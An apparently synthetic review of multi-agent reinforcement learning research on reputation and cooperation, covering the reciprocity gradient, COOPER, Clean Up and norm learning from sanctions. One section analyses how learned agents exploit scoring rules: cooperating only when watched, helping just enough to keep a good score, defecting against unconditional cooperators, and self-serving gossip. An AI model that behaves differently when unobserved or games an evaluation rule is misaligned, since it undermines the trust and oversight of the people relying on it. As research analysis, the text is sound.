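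Lin and colleagues also tried a prisoner's dilemma with two discrete actions, approximating the choice with a smooth function. The learner still learned to discriminate, though it earned extra by sometimes defecting against partners with good scores.

### When everyone is learning

In all these experiments, one agent learns while the others follow fixed rules. Most of those rules already reward a good score or respond to praise, so the learner has to discover an existing incentive. The learner must also be able to represent the other agents with smooth models. All agents see the same public record, so they cannot hold conflicting private opinions. Lin and colleagues treat populations in which every agent learns as outside the scope of their work.

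The linear case suggests why such populations would be harder. If B's donation doesn't depend on A's score, the chain's strength is zero and the derivative is −c. When all agents start with random networks, some may give more to partners with high scores and others less, so these responses can cancel out. Following the exact gradient would then make each agent give less. Anastassacos and colleagues' learners faced a similar problem at the start, when labels carried little information.

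*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports a related result for repeated games without reputations, in populations where each agent follows the gradient of its own payoff. If strategies start evenly spread, opponents are as likely to punish cooperation as to reward it. The first steps of learning then make agents less reciprocal and less forgiving. Slow learners can preserve some reciprocity because they change little during this early phase.

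Opponent-shaping methods try to influence how other agents learn as well as how they act. According to *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation from Self-Interested Agents*, these methods need either privileged access to the other agents' learning algorithms or a number of samples that grows exponentially. Lin and colleagues did not use them for comparison because the opponents in their experiments do not learn.

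The reciprocity gradient appears not to have been independently replicated, and Lin and colleagues did not release their code with the paper. In later work, *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) take a different approach, training many agents at once in a prisoner's dilemma with randomly changing groups. The agents judge what they see by a fixed rule, then average their opinions with those of agents within a set distance. Wu and Silva find that cooperation depends on how far opinions spread. But an agent's reputation is part of its reward, so the agents do not have to learn the value of a good reputation from other agents' behaviour.

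## How a learned policy can exploit the scoring rule

An agent trained only on a game's payoffs may have a reason to keep a good score, but it has no reason to help more often than the score requires. It can exploit the scoring rule in four ways:

- refusing to help when nobody is watching
- helping just often enough to keep its score above the level at which partners help
- taking from partners whose help does not depend on how it treats them
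- sending gossip that changes other agents' scores to its own advantage

Most of the evidence comes from experiments by two groups. Song and colleagues tested COOPER, whose agents learn opinions and actions together, and Lin and colleagues tested the reciprocity gradient, which traces an action's effect through other agents' responses. Neither group set out to study exploitation, apart from one preliminary test of false gossip.

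### Acts that nobody sees

Suppose observers see only a share w of an agent's acts, and an unseen act leaves the agent's label unchanged. If the agent can tell when it is being watched, it can save c by refusing to help when unwatched. Its best policy is then to help only when watched.

If it cannot tell, any refusal might cost it its good label. A bad label lasts until someone next sees the agent help a good partner. In a population of discriminators with good labels, helping therefore brings an expected future benefit of

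wγb / [1 − γ(1 − w)]

With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the expected benefit of helping is about 4.1 when observers see half of all acts (w = 50%), and it still exceeds the cost when they see only one act in 35. An agent that can't tell when it is observed can therefore learn to help all the time, whereas one that can tell would help only half the time at w = 50%.

However, rare checks increase the harm to an agent caught in an honest mistake. If observers see 10% of acts and catch an accidental refusal, the agent's bad label lasts ten rounds on average, and it loses about 50 in donations, before discounting. A learner would also seldom experience the consequences of refusing, so it would need more training to discover them. Observing every act avoids both problems but requires paying for more monitoring.

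There is little evidence that learning agents use this exploit. In both sets of experiments, the partner always saw what the agent did, so no agent could act unobserved. The students in Engelmann and Fischbacher's helping game helped about half as often when their scores were private, but that does not show what a learning agent would do.

### Helping just often enough

Suppose each agent has one public score that starts at 0 and cannot exceed 1. Helping raises it by 0.25, refusing lowers it by 0.25, and partners help anyone whose score is above 0.5. An agent with a score of 1 can refuse once and drop to 0.75, then help once and return to 1. If it keeps alternating, its partners always help it, even though it refuses half the time. It cannot keep refusing more often than this without losing their help, because it must offset each refusal with an act of help.

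The table shows the payoff from this over 50 rounds at b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, if both players act in every round. The agent must first help three times without being helped in return to raise its score above 0.5.

| Policy | Rounds in which the agent helps | Rounds in which partners help it | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always help | 50 | 47 | 8.5 |
| Help three times, then alternate | 27 | 47 | 15.4 |
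| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is a simplified version of a test in which Song and colleagues placed one COOPER agent among nine agents that defect unless their partner's reputation is above 0.5. Their test uses the same payoffs, steps and threshold, but each of the nine has its own opinion of COOPER and learns only part of what the others have seen. When an agent changes its opinion after an encounter, its neighbours change theirs by a fraction of that amount. According to the printed formula, the neighbours do not pass this adjustment on to their own neighbours.

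On average, one act of help raises another agent's opinion by at most 0.056, half from direct experience and half from gossip. COOPER therefore has to help for about ten rounds, instead of three, before a typical partner helps it. Strict alternation is also risky, because a partner may happen to see or hear about several refusals in a row.

Ten rounds of helping followed by alternation would give a cooperation rate of about 60%. Song and colleagues describe COOPER's cooperation in this test as high and sustained, so it probably helped more often than that. COOPER may have helped more to avoid the risk of falling below a partner's threshold, or it may not have learned that it could help less. It had the information needed to learn this, since its policy takes its neighbours' opinions of it as an input. Repeating the test with a single public score would remove that risk, and COOPER's cooperation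 should fall towards one half if it can learn this exploit.

COOPER also cooperated at a high rate with agents that copy their partner's last action, but alternating would not have increased its reward there, because refusing such a partner saves 0.3 and loses 0.5 the next time the two meet.

The exploit depends on the gap between the highest score and the threshold for receiving help. If partners helped only agents with a score above 0.75, an agent that refused once would lose 0.5 in the next round, more than the 0.3 it saved by refusing. But the scoring rule also lowers an agent's score when it refuses a defector. Without the gap, the agent would lose help for that refusal too, which is the main weakness of image scoring. A norm under which agents keep their score when they refuse bad partners would solve this, but observers would then also need to know the recipient's reputation.

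The starting score matters if agents can change identity. If newcomers started at 1, an agent could refuse twice, discard its identity and start again, so it would always receive help and never give any. Starting newcomers at 0 prevents this, but each honest newcomer then has to lose 0.9 in payoff before anyone helps it, as much as it gains from four and a half rounds of mutual cooperation. Neither group let its agents change identity, so this exploit has only been worked out by arithmetic.

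### Defecting against partners in good standing

One learner trained by Lin and colleagues found a way to defect and still receive cooperation. It played a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. Both players act at once, then each sends a signal about the other. The learner's two possible partners follow stern judging.

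Over ten runs, the learner earned an average of 3.62 per round, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Mutual cooperation would have given it 3, so it must have defected against a cooperating partner in at least 31% of its rounds. Lin and colleagues explain that it periodically defects against partners in good standing and collects the payoff of 5 before the partners' gossip lowers its score. They report the best point in each run, which inflates the average somewhat, but probably not enough to account for the gap of 0.62.

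This would not benefit the learner if partners looked only at its latest label. The learner would get 5 for defecting and then nothing in the next round, when it had to cooperate with a defecting partner to repair its label. Its average would be 2.5 per round, less than it would get by cooperating throughout.

If scores average all past signals, as in the donation-game experiments, an agent that defects against good partners in 31% of rounds has a score of about 0.69. Its partners remain more likely to cooperate than to defect as long as its score is above 0.5. Like the threshold rule, averaging lets the agent offset some defections with earlier cooperation.

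Giving more weight to recent signals would reduce this slack, and it need not make cooperation less rewarding when signals are accurate. In a donation game with partners that report each act honestly, the learner's payoff was 4.36 when they remembered only the latest signal and 4.26 when they remembered everything. But it would also make observers' mistakes more harmful. In the prisoner's dilemma, one false signal would lower a cooperator's payoff by 3 if partners looked only at the latest signal, whereas it would change an average of 20 signals by no more than 0.05.

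### Partners that help regardless

The learner also played the prisoner's dilemma with an unconditional defector and a proud cooperator, which responds only to its own score. As long as others kept praising the proud cooperator, the learner could therefore defect against it without losing its cooperation.

Lin and colleagues attribute the learner's 2.47 per round to raising the proud cooperator's reputation and refusing to support the defector, but mutual cooperation with the proud cooperator and mutual defection with the defector would average only 2. To earn 2.47, the learner must have defected in at least 47% of its rounds with the proud cooperator while that partner cooperated.

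COOPER was more restrained. Song and colleagues placed it with two unconditional cooperators, two agents that help only partners with a reputation above 0.5, and five that copy their partner's last action unless the partner's reputation is below 0.25. COOPER cooperated slightly less with the unconditional cooperators than with the others. Song and colleagues explain that it did not defect against them completely because news of this would have spread through the network and damaged its reputation.

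The printed gossip formula suggests that refusing only the two unconditional cooperators would have done limited damage to COOPER's reputation. Nearly all the other agents' opinions of it would still rise on average, because it would be helping them directly, but they would rise more slowly, so COOPER would wait longer for help. A better policy would be to help everyone at first, then refuse the unconditional cooperators once its reputation was secure. COOPER meets those two about 11 times per episode, so refusing every time would save it at most 3.3 per episode.

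COOPER's slight reduction in help may be a partial version of this policy, or COOPER may not have learned to tell the types apart reliably. One could test whether gossip restrained COOPER by stopping the unconditional cooperators from sharing their opinions. If Song and colleagues are right, COOPER should then refuse to help these cooperators far more often.

The partners' behavior makes this exploit possible, but whether the exploiter loses help from other agents depends on the norm. Under stern judging, an unconditional helper gets a bad label whenever it helps a bad partner, and other agents can then refuse to help it without losing their own good labels. Simple standing protects unconditional helpers because they keep their good labels, and an agent that refuses to help them gets a bad one. But simple standing also gives agents less reason to refuse defectors.

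### Gossip that serves the sender

In one experiment, Lin and colleagues trained only the learner's gossip and fixed its donations to match each partner's score. When the other agents judged acts without considering the recipient's reputation, the learner came to give everyone the highest rating regardless of their actions, so its ratings carried no information. Higher ratings made the learner donate more, which improved its own score and brought it more donations. The inflated ratings did little harm because no one in this group was a defector.

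When partners used the simple standing or stern judging norm, the learned signal stayed close to the actual donation. Lin and colleagues conclude that the best response is to match such a norm rather than inflate ratings. But the closeness of signal and donation is weak evidence of honesty, because when nearly everyone donates nearly everything, an honest rating is almost the same as a constant high one. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the best signal in these populations as constant.

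Inflating praise no longer benefits the learner once there is a defector to avoid. With one proud cooperator, one defector, b = 10 and c = 5, a learner that praised both would donate fully to both and break even. By praising only the cooperator, the learner could earn up to 1.25 per interaction, and it earned 1.20.

In one set of runs, most of the learned signals rose more steeply than the donations, so the learner exaggerated the difference between generous and stingy partners. Its gossip raised the standing of an agent that would then help it, but that agent was in fact generous, so rating it above stingy agents was still correct. The experiment did not include a case in which the learner could gain by condemning a generous agent or praising a stingy one.

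In a preliminary test that comes closer to false gossip, Song and colleagues let COOPER agents misreport their opinions, and cooperation fell from 72.6% to 47%. They do not report whether the agents that lied earned more, so cooperation may have fallen because agents profited from lying or just because gossip had become less informative. Comparing payoffs in a group where only some agents can lie would help separate these explanations.

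A sender can mislead in more ways with language than with a single number. Zhu, Lin and colleagues find in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) that free-form gossip can sustain cooperation among self-interested language-model agents. Lin and colleagues point out that those agents already have social reasoning from earlier training, so the result does not show what a learner would discover from payoffs alone.

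False gossip works when listeners believe every message. Song and colleagues suggest training agents to detect false messages, or having each agent keep a trust score for every neighbour, based on how well that neighbour's past gossip matches what the agent later observes. The second approach requires agents to meet the subjects of the gossip, which happens less often in the large groups where indirect reciprocity is most useful.

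A trust score can also penalise honest neighbours. Suppose a neighbour with a bad label truthfully reports that agent X refused to help it. X then helps the listener, whose label is good. The report now looks false, although X is a discriminator and followed the norm both times. To avoid this mistake, the listener would need to know the neighbour's reputation at the time of the refusal.

Designers could instead reduce what a sender gains from gossip. Collecting ratings from more agents gives each sender less influence, but it also weakens the incentive to send useful signals. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, preventing agents from meeting the same partner twice had a similar effect, and the learner ended up sending the same signal every time.

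## Deep agents in games of movement and memory

In the donation game, an agent helps by choosing one of two actions, and an observer only has to see which one it chose. In a game where agents move around a map, helping can take dozens of steps. An agent may have to stop collecting rewards, walk somewhere else and work there for a while before anyone benefits. An observer then needs rules for what counts as help, whether a failed attempt earns credit, and how long the credit for a finished job lasts.

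Learning to help is also harder in these games, because an agent that moves around a map at random rarely finishes a job that benefits anyone else. In a simple donation game, a donor that acts at random donates half the time, so it soon experiences the consequences.

### The river and the orchard

Clean Up, the game that McKee and colleagues used, has both difficulties. Five players share a map of 23 by 16 squares with an orchard and, some distance away, a river. Each apple a player collects is worth 1 point. Pollution builds up in the river, and the more there is, the more slowly apples regrow. In the version for learning agents, the chance of an apple regrowing in a given step is

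0.03 × (0.32 − F) / 0.32

where F is the polluted share of the river. The chance is 3% when the river is clean, 1.5% when 16% of it is polluted, and zero from 32% upwards. Each training episode began with an empty orchard and a river too polluted for apples to grow, so no one could collect any until someone had cleaned. Players could also fine each other, at a cost of 1 point to the sender and 50 to the target.

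Each agent had its own neural network, which took in figures for recent cleaning and an image of the agent's surroundings. The network included a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next. McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents per condition, each for 100 million steps.

The designers chose to measure help by a contribution level that falls by 3% at every step, then rises by 1 if the agent cleaned during that step. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a cleaning step loses half its weight after 23 steps and 95% after about 100, so an agent has to keep returning to the river to keep a good record. An agent that starts from zero and cleans for 30 steps in a row reaches a level of about 20. About 65 steps after it stops, its level is back below 2.8, roughly the average in the groups that cleaned most.

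### A penalty for falling behind

The intrinsic reward that McKee and colleagues added for reputation is

r = −α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the agent's own contribution level and c̄ is the group's average. Depending on the agent, α ranged from 2.4 to 3.0 and β from 0.16 to 0.20. An agent therefore loses about 2.7 for each unit its contribution falls below the average and about 0.18 for each unit above it.

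Suppose one agent has a level of 5 and the other four have 0, so the average is 1. Each idle agent loses 2.7 per step, and the cleaner loses 0.72. If one idle agent raises its level to 1, the average becomes 1.2 and that agent's penalty drops to 0.54. One agent's cleaning therefore gives the others a strong reason to start, and each agent that starts raises the average for the rest. If no one cleans, there is no penalty, so the first cleaning has to come from exploration or the pursuit of apples.

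The formula uses the group's average contribution, regardless of who did the work. In the identifiable condition, agents received the contribution levels of all five players. In the anonymous condition, according to McKee and colleagues, an agent received no information about cleaning by players more than nine squares away. An agent in the orchard could therefore miss much of the work at the river, underestimate the average and avoid the penalty. Anonymity in this model mainly hides how much others are doing. Showing agents the true average without names would restore the full penalty.

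### Agents and people compared

McKee and colleagues tested 24 groups of five trained agents in each condition. They also recruited 120 people, who played in 24 groups of five and were paid according to their points. Every human group played seven episodes in each condition. In the identifiable condition, players had different colours and could see a bar showing each person's recent cleaning. In the anonymous condition, all the other players looked alike and people saw only their own bar.

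| Group averages per episode | Identifiable | Anonymous | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents: steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 | +41% |
| Agents: points | 604 | 339 | +78% |
| People: steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | +18% |
| People: points | 1,227 | 982 | +25% |

The human episodes were twice as long and apples grew under different settings, so only the percentages in the rows for people and agents can be compared. People and agents both did better when identifiable, but the effect was much larger for agents. Anonymous human groups still cleaned 85% as much as identifiable ones and earned 80% as many points, so McKee and colleagues overstate the difference when they write that the anonymous groups failed to organise.

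People said they cared more about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable, averaging 4.0 on a seven-point scale, than when they were not, averaging 1.8. This supports the idea that reputation motivated them. But the five bars also showed them when others had stopped cleaning and whom they might fine, and either could have increased cleaning even if people didn't care about their reputations.

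McKee and colleagues also conclude that both agents and people organised the work by taking turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories. Their turn-taking score is 0 if one player makes every visit and 1 if all five rotate perfectly. Agents scored 0.75 when identifiable and 0.56 when anonymous, while people scored 0.62 and 0.58 respectively.

If each visitor were drawn at random from the five players, the score would be about 0.59. When identifiable, the agents clearly rotated more than random visits would produce, but the people barely did. A small rise in the human score could just mean that people shared the visits more equally, in no particular order.

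The agents may have learned to rotate because of the scoring rule itself. An agent that has just cleaned has a high level and can eat apples without being penalized, while those that cleaned longest ago have fallen below the average and are penalized. Retraining the agents with a slower decay would test this, because each visit to the river would then protect an agent for longer.

### Two papers about one experiment

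*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, published in 2025, reports on the same 120 people, with the same group averages and statistical results, as the paper McKee and colleagues posted in 2021 and revised in 2023. It is therefore not a replication, and the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

The later paper differs mostly in its interpretation. It does not claim that reputation is necessarily what sustains human cooperation in Clean Up, or that its model is the only one that could fit. It also describes the agents' anonymous condition differently, as adding substantial noise to the contribution figures. This difference matters because a limited range hides distant work, whereas noise makes every figure unreliable.

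The later paper links the intrinsic reward to competitive altruism, the theory that people try to appear more generous than others because a generous image brings benefits later. The formula only partly fits this theory. It penalises an agent for doing less than the group average, but it also slightly penalises doing more, so the intrinsic reward is highest exactly at the average and agents have no reason to outdo others.

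### Whether a taste for reputation shows that reputation pays

Clean Up gives players little opportunity to reward a good reputation. Apples grow for everyone, so players can't reserve them for those who cleaned, and they can treat a free-rider worse only by fining them. According to the later paper, the aim was to study a reputation mechanism that works without punishment.

Among the human players, those who cleaned more than their group's average collected fewer apples than the group average, by about one apple per extra step of cleaning. Groups that averaged one more step of cleaning collected about 3.7 more apples per person. Cleaning therefore helped the group but left the cleaner behind the others, and there is no sign in these figures that the others made up the difference.

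The incentives were also milder than in a prisoner's dilemma. A person who cleaned little while the other four cleaned a lot collected about 466 apples, compared with 372 each when all five cleaned a lot. But a person who cleaned a lot while the other four cleaned little collected 150, compared with 110 each when all five cleaned little. On these averages, a person did better by cleaning when the rest of the group did almost none, as in a snowdrift game. The groups happened to behave differently, so other differences between them could have contributed to these results.

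As with introspective rewards, the designer supplies the agents' incentive, so it exists whether or not anyone responds to their record. The experiment shows that agents whose intrinsic reward penalizes contributing less than others will contribute more when they can see what others contribute. It does not show whether a good record would be worth having for agents without this penalty. The most useful control would show agents everyone's contribution levels but give them no intrinsic reward.

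It is also hard to tell how strong the added incentive was. The later paper states that the intrinsic reward was small compared with the game reward by the end of training, but the printed formulas imply the opposite. At the level of cleaning in the identifiable groups, even agents that spread their cleaning randomly over the episode would lose about 1 point per step to the penalty, while they earned about 0.12 per step in the game. Some scaling factor is probably missing from the description. The reported statistical test does not show that the intrinsic reward was small, only that it was lower than the game reward. Because the intrinsic reward can never be above zero, it would be lower however large the penalty was.

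### Learning what the group disapproves of

In Clean Up, the designers told the agents through the formula that cleaning was the good deed. The later paper lists this as a limitation and suggests that agents might instead learn the norm from punishment, as in earlier work by Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Their agents start with no rule about which behaviour is good. Each one learns it as follows:

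1. When another agent comes within range, an agent can hit it with a "zapping" beam or leave it alone. A zap counts as disapproval, and leaving the other agent alone counts as approval.
2. All agents receive a record of every such decision, including the image that the deciding agent saw just beforehand.
3. Each agent trains a classifier, a separate neural network, to predict from the image whether a zap followed.
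4. An agent that zaps another gets a bonus if its own classifier predicted a zap and a penalty if it did not. In the main experiments, the penalty was twice the bonus.

The two games are harder versions of familiar problems. In one, 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone gains if the field is mostly one colour, but half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green. The other game is a version of Clean Up in which the river has two kinds of pollution. Apples don't grow if agents clean both equally, so they have to agree on which kind to clean as well as share the work.

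The games also make extended behaviour easy to judge by showing it in an agent's colour. An agent turns red when it plants a red berry, and a grey agent has usually been eating instead of working. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to meeting a child with chocolate on its face, whose guilt is obvious even to someone who didn't see the theft. Their classifier needs only a single image because the agent's colour reflects its latest work.

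### How a weak pattern becomes a norm

Vinitsky and colleagues describe a bandwagon effect, in which the classifier magnifies patterns that arise by chance early in training. Their training method helps explain this. Because zaps are rare, they give examples with a zap the same total weight as examples without one. The classifier then predicts a zap for any behaviour that agents punish more often than average, even if they rarely punish it.

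Suppose agents meet grey and red agents equally often, and zap grey ones 4% of the time and red ones 2% of the time. Under equal weighting, an accurate classifier gives grey a score of about 0.57 and red about 0.40. The cut-off is 0.5, so agents get a bonus for zapping grey agents and a penalty for zapping red ones. A gap of two percentage points has thus produced a rule about whom to punish, and later punishment will widen the gap.

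Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the river game 10 times. In both, groups with the classifier earned more in total than groups without it, even after subtracting losses from punishment. In the berry game, the most common colour covered more than half the field on average. Agents with the classifier zapped about as often as those without it in the berry game and more often in the river game, so the gain must have come from whom they zapped and when, rather than from punishing less.

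The groups did not always learn a good norm. Some settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. If all agents eat the same number of berries, a field of blue gives an average reward of 1 per berry, while a field of red or green gives 1.5. The classifier helps agents agree on a norm, but it cannot compare that norm with the alternatives.

Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifier after 50 million steps. When they let it continue, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. One explanation they offer is that once punishment has stopped agents from free-riding, the classifier gets no new examples of free-riders being zapped and may stop identifying free-riding as something the group disapproves of. Freezing the classifier avoids this, but then it cannot adapt if the group's norm changes.

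Agents could also learn from private information. When each classifier used only the decisions its own agent had observed, groups in the river game earned less than they did with the public record but more than groups without classifiers.

In these games, third parties punish agents with a bad record by zapping those whose colour the group disapproves of. McKee and colleagues' intrinsic reward does not depend on others responding this way. However, the third parties zap partly because the designers reward them for it. Dasgupta and Musolesi similarly found that agents did not learn to punish unless doing so increased their reward. The record is also very short, because a free-rider can change its colour by doing one approved task. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier depends on a visible cue, and suggest that one trained on short video clips could learn other norms.

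### Remembering what others did

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) had agents watch others' actions as they happened and remember them with a 128-unit recurrent layer. The agents had no scores or colours to read. They played a prisoner's dilemma equivalent to a donation game with b = 4 and c = 2.

Agents trained only on their own payoffs learned to defect, so Baker changed the rewards during training. At the start of each episode, he randomly divided the agents into groups whose members shared payoffs according to random weights. An agent in a group of one kept its own payoff. Each agent saw these weights with random noise added, and the amount of noise differed between agents. In the tests, agents received only their own payoffs and knew that this was the case.

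A two-player calculation shows why agents would learn to watch their partners. If an agent's reward gives weight w to its partner's payoff, helping subtracts 2(1 − w) from its reward and adds 4w, so the agent gains by helping when w is above one third. Under Baker's sampling rule, w is above one third in about three out of eight cases. An agent without a clear view of the weights doesn't know whether its partner has this reason to cooperate, and its best way to find out is to watch what the partner does.

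In the two-player game, agents trained this way cooperated with each other, and they defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. These results required the noise to differ between the two agents. When both received the same noisy information, they ended up defecting.

### Two tests of reputation in memory

To study indirect reciprocity, Baker used three agents. In each round, two agents drawn at random played while the third watched. An episode lasted 20 rounds on average. Each agent was identified by a code of 16 random numbers that changed every episode, so reputations could not carry over between episodes.

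In the first test, the trained agent watched another agent play a fixed partner that either always cooperated or always defected. In the last round, the trained agent played that partner for the first time. It defected much more often against the defector than against the cooperator. Agents trained without shared rewards, or with shared rewards but no noise, never learned to do this.

This result rules out direct reciprocity, but it does not prove that the agent kept a record of each individual. The other player had probably started defecting against the defector too, so the watching agent would have seen mutual defection in one version of the test and more cooperation in the other. An agent that matched the general level of cooperation, without remembering who did what, could also have passed.

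In Baker's second test, the trained agent played a few rounds with a cooperative partner, watched that partner play against a defector, and then played against both. An agent that matched the general level of cooperation would treat the two alike. The trained agents cooperated more with the familiar partner than with the defector, by up to 60% in some runs, but Baker describes their behaviour as far from perfect.

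The agents therefore remembered something about individuals. But the trained agent had already cooperated with one of the two, so it may have favoured that partner because it remembered their rounds together. The test also can't show which norm the agent used. If the partner defected against the defector while the agent watched, this would count against the partner under image scoring but in its favour under stern judging. The test would be much more informative without the opening rounds, because the agent would then have to judge the partner only by how it treated a defector.

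### Why old versions of the agents helped

During training, Baker sometimes replaced an agent with an earlier version of itself. In the second test, memory alone was not enough for agents to track reputations. Only those that had also met many earlier versions and trained with noise showed any sign of doing so.

At a replacement rate of 10%, at least one of an agent's two companions is an earlier version in 19% of episodes. Earlier versions behave differently from current ones, so an agent that treats both companions alike will sometimes treat one of them wrongly. If every agent followed the latest policy, their behaviour would vary less and remembering who did what would bring less reward. Baker suggests that more varied partners could improve the result further. He also reports that reputation emerged much more reliably in later experiments in which some agents gained from others' losses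 during training.

Unlike seeded discriminators, which reward a good label directly, the earlier versions used in this training method follow no particular norm. They mainly give the agent a reason to tell its partners apart.

Baker's method also produced cooperation in a version of Clean Up, but the evidence for remembered reputations does not extend to his games of movement. In Clean Up, sharing rewards at random during training was enough, and the noise made no difference. Agents that had learned to value each other's payoffs could clean the river without tracking who else had cleaned it.

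In another of his games, three agents with simulated bodies competed for food that could support only two. After training, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, which suggests that the other two had formed an alliance against it. To maintain such an alliance, an agent must recognise its ally but need not judge how that ally treats others.

### Work since 2025

More recent work on learned reputation, including Ren and colleagues' LR2 and Lin and colleagues' reciprocity gradient, has mostly returned to games in which helping is a single choice. Song and colleagues, however, tested COOPER in the coin game, where agents move around a grid to collect coins, and found that it brought a moderate gain.

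Lin and colleagues' method would be hard to use in Clean Up. It would have to model how other agents respond and also predict how hundreds of small movements change the river, the orchard and what each observer sees. Prediction errors are already a problem in the donation game, and in Clean Up they could build up over the 1,000 steps of each episode.
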